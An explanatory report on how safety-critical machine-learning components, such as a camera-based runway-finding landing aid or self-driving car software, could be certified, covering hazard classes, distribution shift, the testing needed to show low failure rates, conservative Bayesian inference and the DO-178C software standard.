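# Certifying machine-learning components for safety-critical use when non-ideal conditions are hard to test

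## What is certification, and what changes when a component is learned from data?

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a product meets its safety requirements. Aircraft, medical devices and railway signals all need some form of certification before they enter service, because a malfunction can injure or kill. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the finding for aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for cars. The certifier seldom has an accident record to consult, so it bases its decision on the maker's argument and evidence, most of it gathered before the product enters service.

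A growing number of products contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A typical example is a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers use training because nobody can write down rules for recognising a runway from pixels. But nobody can tell by inspecting the finished component what it will do with a kind of image that its makers never collected. A certifier has to ask about those images, such as ones with glare, smoke, snow over the markings or a half-repainted runway.

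The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is the fullest recent statement of the problem. Written by an expert committee, it describes the field as of the end of 2024. Its central finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and have little to do with each other. It also describes a technical gap. The best image classifier it cites labels 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the classifier dates from 2019, the report gives no unit for the one-in-a-billion rate, and mislabeling a benchmark picture harms nobody. Even so, the classifier's error rate is thirty million times the baseline, and the committee concluded that existing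 machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap, so the system around the component has to. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work also sharply limits the technology's economic impact.

### From hazards to failure rates

No product is perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. The National Academies committee defines a system as safe once its risk falls below the level society accepts for that kind of system.

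Aviation has the most explicit version of the process. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to satisfy the rule for aircraft systems, describes it for large airliners. The FAA changed the rule itself the same year in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), partly to bring it closer to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rule, so the process is now nearly the same in the US and the EU.

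The maker begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function of the airplane and its systems stopped or went wrong. For example, a landing aid might report no runway, which the pilots would notice, or it might report the runway fifty metres to the left of its true position, which at night they might not notice in time. Each such outcome is called a failure condition. The engineers classify it by the severity of its effects, accounting for any weather or phase of flight that makes it worse, and the class determines how often it is allowed to occur.

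| Severity | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Rate per flight hour, at most about | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, physical distress and possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | B |
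| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | A |

The FAA traces the figure of one in a billion to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That allowed one per ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the values because the airplanes certified under them have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting one of them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

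Besides having a low failure rate, a system must be designed so that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, so designers add backup channels. To predict how often the channels would fail together, they draw a fault tree, which starts from the catastrophe and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Two channels that each fail independently once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation assumes independence, and the FAA counts any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If two copies of the same trained network both failed on the same foggy image, the FAA would presumably count that as one failure.

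At the end, the maker submits the analysis, the test results and the list of maintenance duties that the analysis relies on. Many industries call the assembled argument a safety case. Some authorities get involved much earlier than others. The National Academies committee observes that the FAA generally takes part from early in development, while the American car regulator more often gets involved near the end.

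### Hardware faults and design errors

A system can misbehave because a part breaks or because its design is wrong. Parts break more or less at random, as when a bearing wears out or a chip burns. The maker can estimate a failure rate from the history of parts of the same type, though the FAA acknowledges that these data are typically not precise. A design is wrong when the requirements, drawings or code contain a mistake. The FAA calls such a mistake an error and distinguishes it from a failure, though an error may cause failures. A design error has no wear-out history from which to estimate a rate. It is present in every copy of the product and has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and every copy that receives that input misbehaves in the same way.

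The maker of a simple system can find errors with tests that cover everything the system can do. The FAA accepts that such testing may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The maker may then rely on process assurance, in which the authority accepts a component without a measured failure rate because its makers developed and checked it by a prescribed process. The letters in the table show how strict the process must be, with A the strictest. Other industries use similar "safety integrity levels" from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee suggests traffic lights as an example of level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls as an example of level 4.

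The FAA intends its probability figures, including the one-in-a-billion figure, only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, which in practice mostly means hardware. In the safety argument, conventional software has a lettered assurance level instead of a failure probability.

### A component whose specification is its data

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, people collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as whether an image contains a runway and where its corners are. An algorithm then adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, to reduce the error, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The error rarely reaches zero. Even when it does, nothing guarantees that it will be zero on new images, because the existing statistical guarantees depend on assumptions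 that don't hold in practice.

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 research papers. The change they identify is that an algorithm infers the rules from examples during training, instead of a programmer writing them. A specification now has to cover the data and the training as well as the code. In 2021 they found no certification method for such software, but authorities have since begun to fill that gap.

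Aviation's software standard requires the maker to link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of those lines and to the results, so that an inspector can confirm that the code meets each requirement and that no code is there without a reason. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why this traceability fails for a neural network that finds runways. Different inputs activate different subsets of its millions of parameters, so nobody can follow one parameter to its effect on the output. The network's intermediate stages also have no meaning that a person could check. Its parameters come from data, whereas those of a conventional controller come from physics or from a requirement, so the maker would have to go back to the data to justify a parameter.

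This is why the National Academies committee treats the training data as the component's real specification, and adds that this specification "will always be incomplete". The number of possible grey images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 24,000 digits, so any data set can cover only a negligible fraction of them. Safety therefore depends on assuming smoothness, which means that an input between known examples will get an answer between their answers. The committee notes that some learning algorithms have difficulty satisfying this assumption. Its example is a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, because nothing in the training examples ruled that out.

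A misread image fits neither of the old categories well. It resembles a design error, because every copy of the component makes the same mistake on the same image. But no reviewer can point to a faulty line of code, and good components misread a fairly steady percentage of images, which tempts engineers to quote a failure rate as they would for a bearing. Quoting a rate is reasonable as long as everyone remembers that it depends on the images as well as the component, and changes when the mix of images changes, even if the component stays the same. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards where a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

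### The operational design domain and departures from it

The mix of conditions is normally defined by the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which a component or system should work. For an automated aircraft, these might be the location, weather, time of day and type of runway. Durand and colleagues also ask for the expected proportions of these conditions, which make up the operational profile. The profile is much harder to supply than the ODD, because a maker can choose the conditions but can only predict their proportions.

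In this report, a departure is any condition that the design does not properly cover. The most obvious departures are outside the ODD, such as when a driver-assistance system meant for dry motorways in daylight is still running at dusk in the rain. Conditions inside the ODD that the training data hardly cover are harder to notice and probably more common. For example, a landing aid may be approved for all paved runways but trained on very few wet ones at sunset. Pilots landing in those conditions would be within the approved limits and have no reason to take extra care.

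Novelty is a departure of a kind that nobody listed or collected data on beforehand. The National Academies committee distinguishes closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, from open ones, where new objects keep appearing. A fenced-off factory robot works in a nearly closed world, while a car on a public road works in an open one and will meet novel vehicles and obstacles even within its ODD.

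Low light, fog, smoke and dust can also make the sensor signal ambiguous, and one object can hide another. Some people may try to make the component fail. A perturbation too small for the eye to notice made one well-known network classify a school bus as an ostrich, and stickers on real objects have fooled vision systems outside the laboratory. The National Academies committee reports that the best accuracy on one established test of resistance to such attacks had not risen much above 70 percent. Unlike bad weather, an attacker searches for the component's weaknesses, so a certifier can learn little about attacks from a failure frequency estimated from past flights.

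Machine-learning engineers call most of this distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Gaps in the training data cause it, as does training on simulated images, which never match real ones exactly. It can also arise when every input is familiar and only the proportions change. Training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so a component does worse where the rare cases are more common. The committee's example is a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then installed in a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

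### Adding up the risk

A system can defend itself against departures. A runtime monitor checks during use whether the learned component deserves trust at that moment, and if it does not, the system switches to a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a simpler controller. With those two pieces in place, the chance of a dangerous failure on any one use splits into parts:

Harm per use = P(no departure) × P(failure given none) + P(departure) × [P(missed) × P(failure given missed) + P(detected) × P(fallback fails)]

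A landing aid that finds the runway by camera might have a go-around as its fallback, in which the pilots climb away and try again. The figures here are invented. On 1 approach in 1,000, conditions fall outside those the aid was designed for. The monitor misses 5 percent of these cases, and 10 percent of the missed cases end in a dangerous failure. The go-around fails once in 100,000 attempts. When conditions stay within the design, the aid fails dangerously once in a million approaches.

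| Route to harm | Calculation | Per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Failure without a departure | 0.999 × 0.000001 | 1.0 |
| Missed departure | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Detected departure, failed go-around | 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 6.0 |

Suppose that a wrong runway position counts as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in ten million per flight hour. A landing aid operates for only a few minutes of each flight, and the FAA does not let makers average such a risk over the whole flight. It applies the limit per flight, which here means 1 in ten million per approach. The aid's risk is sixty times that limit. Five sixths of the risk comes from departures from its design conditions, so even if the component were flawless within those conditions, the risk would still be about fifty times the limit.

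Better monitoring would help, but it would have to be much better. With the other figures unchanged, the monitor could miss no more than about 9 departures in 10,000 before the departures alone reached the limit, leaving no room for ordinary failures. Making the monitor more sensitive would also cause more false alarms, which count in the first term of the formula, and each one sends the airplane into an unnecessary go-around. A false alarm on one ordinary approach in a hundred would add 1 in ten million, which equals the entire limit.

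The other option is to reduce the consequences of the failure. In Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table, failing to detect the runway is only a major failure condition, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per approach. That is ten times looser than the FAA's figure for the class, but the invented aid would meet either limit. The severity class can easily matter more than any improvement to the network. It depends on what the pilots and the other systems can catch, and engineers settle it early, largely by judgement.

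The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If departures happen on 1 approach in 100, the total rises to about 51 in a million, and if they happen on 1 in 10,000, it falls to 1.5 in a million. A certifier who cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth does not know the risk to within a factor of thirty.

Some of the inputs can be estimated. Testing in design conditions provides evidence about the failure rate when there is no departure from those conditions, although demonstrating a rate of one in a million already takes a great deal of testing. Go-arounds are a routine procedure with an existing record. The maker can measure how often the monitor misses departures that people have anticipated and staged. According to the National Academies committee, however, nobody can test before deployment whether those departures resemble future novel ones.

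The two terms that the certifier cannot readily obtain are P(departure), the probability that conditions depart from the design, and P(failure given missed), the probability that the component fails when they do and nothing raises an alarm. Aviation has tried harder than most industries to tabulate the first. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume a probability of 1 for meeting a condition that the design covers, and publishes accepted figures for some rarer ones, such as 1 in 100 per flight hour for icing from unusually large droplets. For icing beyond what the airplane's certificate allows, the FAA lists "No accepted standard data", even though icing is one of aviation's most familiar hazards. For learned components, the National Academies committee lists as an open research question whether anyone can bound the distribution shift that a system will meet, or estimate how many kinds of object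 are missing from its training data.

The second term is more awkward, because the maker needs examples of novel conditions to measure how a component behaves in them. As the National Academies committee remarks, anyone who collects novel inputs will usually want to train on them, after which they are no longer novel.

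## How much testing would show that a component is safe enough?

The landing aid's failure rate in ordinary conditions should be the easiest of its unknowns to measure. The maker flies many approaches and divides the number of dangerous failures by the number of approaches. But a component good enough to certify rarely fails, so even a long campaign will probably record no dangerous failures. Since that wouldn't show that the failure rate is zero, the certifier needs an upper limit on how high the rate could be given those results.

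### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that the aid fails dangerously on any one approach with an unknown probability p. It gets through a single approach with probability 1 − p, and through n independent approaches in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a long clean run takes remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians stop believing in luck once its probability falls to 5 percent, which gives

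(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million approaches, a maker therefore needs about three million approaches without a failure.

Here, 95 percent confidence means that a component with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. This differs from a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below p, which also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test. Confidence of 99 percent requires 4.6/p trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, 95 percent confidence requires 4.7/p trials in total.

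Good components will often fail the test too. One whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit will still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

The table applies the rule to the FAA's limits for each class of failure condition, to indicate what testing would have to achieve if it were the only evidence.

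| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

With a hundred copies running at once, testing would take four months for the major class, 34 years for the hazardous class and 3,400 years for the catastrophic class. Engineers call a requirement like the last one ultra-high reliability, meaning a failure rate so low that testing alone cannot demonstrate it in a practical time.

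Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a failure rate of one in a billion has practical meaning. They calculate that it gives about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, the requirement is not excessive.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet with learned components. The trials must be independent, but a camera that takes thirty images a second records thousands on one approach, all of the same runway in the same light. The maker should count them as one trial, or not many more. The component must also stay the same throughout, but makers often retrain learned components, and strictly speaking each retraining resets the count to zero. Testers must detect every failure, which for a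 landing aid means knowing the runway's true position on every approach. Finally, the tests must follow the operational profile, so that each condition occurs as often in testing as in real use.

### Hours for aircraft, miles for cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test flight software with a required failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait is still 114 years, and they remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Even these figures are optimistic, because a single failure gives a very poor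 estimate of the rate. The zero-failure rule would require three times as many hours.

Running tests faster than real time helps only with software that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, testing a program that receives one input a month would take 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and a computer that is already busy in flight cannot process them much faster in ground tests.

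Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian inference, which treats the failure rate as uncertain and revises the probabilities of its possible values as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. An observer can need less testing only by starting with a strong belief in the system's reliability. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median of a million hours to the next failure, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing. The observer must then believe that the system meets the requirement before the test begins, and the test adds almost nothing to that belief.

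Cars have an easier target because the benchmark is human drivers, who kill people fairly often. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, an autonomous car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The same fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to show that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the zero-failure test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, or two months.

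Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had reached 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million, the smallest of the RAND figures, later in 2026, so that figure is now within reach for at least one company. But Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers, so they could not have informed the decision to let it start. The company also updates its software as the miles accumulate, so they do not all test the same system.

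### Fixing faults and extrapolating

Makers fix the faults they find, and it seems wasteful to discard all the evidence from before the last fix. Reliability-growth models are meant to use that evidence. They fit a trend to the lengthening gaps between failures and predict the latest version's failure rate without a new round of testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth, and the fitted trend showed each fix reducing it to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that a tester would need about 340,000 years to find it. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000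 to 680,000 years.

Testing has diminishing returns because common faults appear early and rare ones late. Littlewood and Strigini found this pattern in tests of a command-and-control system. After its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after its 130th it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

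Growth models also assume that the latest fix worked. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted eight of them to 51 months of Waymo's reports of disengagements, when control passes from the car to a human driver. After correcting the models for past bias, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety, because if the latest change had made the car much worse, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure. This objection seems even stronger for a learned component, since retraining can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault.

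### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing cannot provide enough confidence, the rest must come from what the assessor believed beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every range of failure rates, and hardly anyone can justify one. The choice of prior matters little when data are plentiful. But when the tests have produced no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

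In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can support and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to an autonomous car in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They want to show a 95 percent probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, using the RAND benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

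Before any road testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets its engineering goal, a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. This confidence might come from a simple backup system, without machine learning, that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The assessor also assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines fail too. The assessor does not specify where between the goal and this limit a good car would lie, or how bad the car might be if it misses the goal.

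Infinitely many priors fit this description. The next step is to find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after a run of miles without a death:

- The 90 percent goes exactly on the engineering goal. This is the worst rate that a car meeting the goal could have, so it makes the clean run as unlikely as possible for a good car.
- The 10 percent goes just above the human rate. A car there is bad enough to make the claim false, but otherwise as good as possible, so it has the best chance of producing a clean run by luck.
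- Nothing goes in between, because a car between the goal and the human rate would satisfy the claim and so raise the assessor's confidence.

That leaves only two hypothetical cars to compare. The odds in favour of the good one start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 percent. Every mile without a death shifts them slightly towards the good car. If θ is the prior confidence, p the claimed limit and g the engineering goal, the number of failure-free miles comes to

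n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − g)

For θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.75 and p − g is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, so the assessor needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor with only 10 percent prior confidence needs 476 million. One with 50 percent needs about 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, although they define confidence differently.

The saving is modest. If an aviation assessor is 90 percent confident in a failure rate a hundred times lower than one in a billion per hour, the same formula gives about 750 million failure-free hours instead of 3 billion, which is still far too many. The result also depends heavily on whether the 90 percent is justified, because the method protects against careless assumptions about the shape of the prior but not against an overconfident assessor. No amount of testing will support a limit stricter than the engineering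 goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about rates below it.

A single death greatly increases the number of test miles needed. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while a Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

Changes to the car or its surroundings can also require many more test miles. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the car needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, well above the original 69 million. The requirement can rise even though the assessor has more evidence than at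 the start, because the strong belief about the engineering goal applied to the first city. For the second, the assessor has only a weaker belief that it is probably no worse. The same numbers apply when the car stays where it is and receives new software, so a maker who retrains often may never finish testing any version.

### What a coarse failure record hides

Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a result is conservative only relative to a particular claim, statistical model and body of evidence, so the method is not guaranteed to err on the side of caution in every case.

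In August 2026 the same researchers published an example of how much this can matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor in an autonomous car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A coarse log records only that a failure occurred, and an assessor with only this log might apply conservative inference to the total number of failures and assume that the result is cautious.

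Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. In the paper's numerical example, the assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion classifications, and believes that neither kind of failure can be rarer than one in 10^15. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct classifications before its first failure. To regain 95 percent confidence, an assessor who accounts for the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further classifications without a failure, while one who ignores the type needs roughly a thousandth of that. An assessor who accounts for the type but can set a minimum only for the total failure rate, not for each kind of failure, cannot regain the lost confidence however long the monitor runs.

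The difference arises because a very good monitor might practically never miss a danger, so that its rare failures are all false alarms. A miss is close to impossible for such a monitor but quite possible for a bad one, so observing one sharply lowers confidence in the monitor. In a coarse log, the miss appears only as "one failure", which could also be a good monitor's false alarm. Salako and Muhammad suggest that an assessor with a coarse log repeat the calculation for every possible split between false alarms and misses, and accept the lowest resulting confidence.

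The figures are illustrative and are not tied to accident rates. One car making ten classifications a second would take nearly 3,000 years to make 900 billion. As a more practical step, a maker can plan before testing starts to record the type of each failure.

### Conditions that the tests left out

A very long run of failure-free tests can reduce confidence that a component is safe enough. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75 percent confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also allows some chance that successes tend to follow successes, failure-free tests raise confidence in the claim at first but eventually lower it. The long record might mean that whoever checked the results missed some failures,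 or that the tests were too easy. Confidence does not fall in this way for software simple enough that it might contain no faults, but nobody can expect that of a learned component that drives a car.

Easy tests are probably the likeliest way for a campaign to mislead the certifier of a learned component. Test crews have good reasons to stay out of dangerous weather, and makers tend to test close to home. Suppose that the landing aid completes three million approaches without a failure, all in fairly good conditions, and that on 1 real approach in 1,000 the conditions are unlike any in the campaign. The tests put no limit on how often the aid fails on those approaches. If it fails on all of them, its failure rate in service is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the campaign seemed to show. Thirty million more approaches in good weather would not help. More generally, if d is the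 share of real use that the campaign did not sample, then

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − d) × 3/n + d

with 95 percent confidence. More testing shrinks the first term and leaves d where it was. To support a limit of one in ten million, the maker would have to show that d is itself below one in ten million, or else bring separate evidence of how the aid behaves in the conditions that the tests left out.

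Tests that match the operational profile largely avoid this problem. Three million approaches picked at random from real service would include about 3,000 of the unusual ones, and the zero-failure rule would cover those too, even if nobody had thought of the conditions beforehand. This is the main advantage of evidence from service, but such evidence comes too late for the first approval and holds only while future use resembles past use. Before approval, a maker can test more in fog or snow and correct for the imbalance afterwards. The correction requires knowing how common fog and snow are on real approaches, so the maker still has to estimate the profile.

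In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could use a growth model to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of learned components, briefly reviews newer statistical models that let the failure rate vary with the conditions. These models make better use of scarce tests, but their estimates for an untested condition can come only from the assessor's prior beliefs or from inference based on other conditions.

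## How was ordinary software certified without a measured failure rate?

No maker has ever tested an airliner's flight software for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because that would take more than a thousand years even with a hundred copies running day and night. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that flight tests before certification might amount to only a thousand flights. Authorities approved the software anyway, and airliners carrying it have been very safe. So the maker of a machine-learned landing aid can fairly object when a certifier asks for a failure rate that Airbus and Boeing never had to measure for their own code.

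The safety record makes the objection hard to dismiss. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, cites more than 22,000 certified jets in service and no passenger-service accident that destroyed the airplane and was attributed to software failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) repeats the claim for crashes of commercial aircraft. But the claim depends on a narrow definition of software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The code did what its requirements specified, so the crashes count as failures of the requirements and the system design. Less serious incidents follow the same pattern. According to Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, essentially all flight-software failures come from improper requirements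 and none from programming errors.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, published in 2012, is the current edition of the standard for airborne software. It lists objectives that the developer must meet, with more at stricter assurance levels, and sets no failure rate for the code.

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
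| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |

The maker writes requirements in layers. System requirements state what the software is for, high-level requirements add the architecture and its safety implications, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from. Reviewers check each layer against the one above it, and for some objectives they must be independent of the development team. The checks can stop at the high-level requirements for level D, but they cover every layer for level C and above.

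Engineers then derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. Some tests use inputs from the normal range, such as a plausible height above the runway. Robustness tests use inputs that should not occur, such as a negative height or a missing reading. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute, a measure called structural coverage. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

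Suppose a program must sound an alarm when the airplane is low and either too fast or off the centreline. In code, the decision is "low AND (fast OR off-centre)". Level B requires decision coverage, which means that the tests must make every decision come out both true and false. Two tests are enough for this decision, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. But a program with AND mistakenly typed in place of OR would pass both tests.

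Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, usually called MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own:

| Test | Low | Too fast | Off-centre | Alarm expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, 1 and 3 only in speed, and 3 and 4 only in centring. Test 1 reveals the typing mistake because the mistyped program stays silent. Testing every combination would take only eight tests here, but a decision with twenty conditions has about a million combinations, for which MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests.

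Rushby points out two less obvious uses of MC/DC. It forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because the tests come from the requirements but must reach every branch. It also exposes code that no test based on the requirements can reach, and experience has shown that such code may still run in circumstances nobody foresaw.

### From correct code to rare failures

None of this measures reliability. Coverage tests do not follow the operational profile, so passing them all does not give a failure rate. Yet meeting seven more objectives moves software from level C to level B, which qualifies it for uses where the tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower. Two more objectives move it to level A, where the tolerable rate is a hundred times lower again. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) finds the step from B to A especially puzzling, because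 under the previous edition it added only MC/DC testing.

One reason for accepting the process is that nobody has anything better, since testing cannot demonstrate such small failure rates. Another is the safety record, which Rushby attributes partly to factors outside the standard. Aviation has few suppliers, most of them experienced, and aircraft makers work closely with them. Designs change slowly, and investigators examine every accident and incident. Daniels suspects that pilots also contribute to the record. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth and disturbed its flight path, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

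There is little direct evidence for the process. Daniels knows of no public data on the defect rate at level A or on what any single objective contributes. Daniels also cites an analysis of military transport software that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, state that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will keep a failure rate below a given threshold.

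### The probability that there is no dangerous fault

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) described two camps in this debate. The "statistical" camp wanted reliability claims to be based on realistic testing or operation, and the "perfectionist" camp wanted convincing evidence that the software had no defects. Littlewood, Strigini, Rushby and others have since worked out how to combine the two kinds of evidence.

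Their idea is that checking for correctness supports a belief about the whole program: that it contains no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Nobody can be certain of this, but an assessor can give it a probability, and a higher one for level A software than for level B. Call that probability c. If the program does have a dangerous fault, let p be its chance of failing on any one use. Then

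P(no dangerous failure in n uses) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)^n

The second term shrinks as the number of uses grows, but the first is constant, so the chance that the fleet never has a dangerous failure cannot fall below c, however long it flies.

Arguing that software probably has no dangerous fault is a big advantage for long-lived products, because the argument doesn't depend on how long the product is used. In an example from Strigini and Povyakalo, a system faces 10,000 independent demands over its lifetime, and the buyer wants to be 90 percent sure that its software causes no accident. The maker could demonstrate a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per demand, or justify a 90 percent probability that the software has no dangerous fault. If the system instead faced a million demands, the maker would have to demonstrate a failure probability 100 times lower, but the 90 percent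 probability of no dangerous fault would still be enough.

They also apply the argument to airliners. The one-in-a-billion figure is a numerical interpretation of a written requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire life of all airplanes of one type. In their view, 90 percent confidence that there are no catastrophic faults would be enough to satisfy the requirement as worded. Rushby and colleagues use 99 percent as their example. Either figure is far less strict than one in a billion, and it seems a careful process might achieve it.

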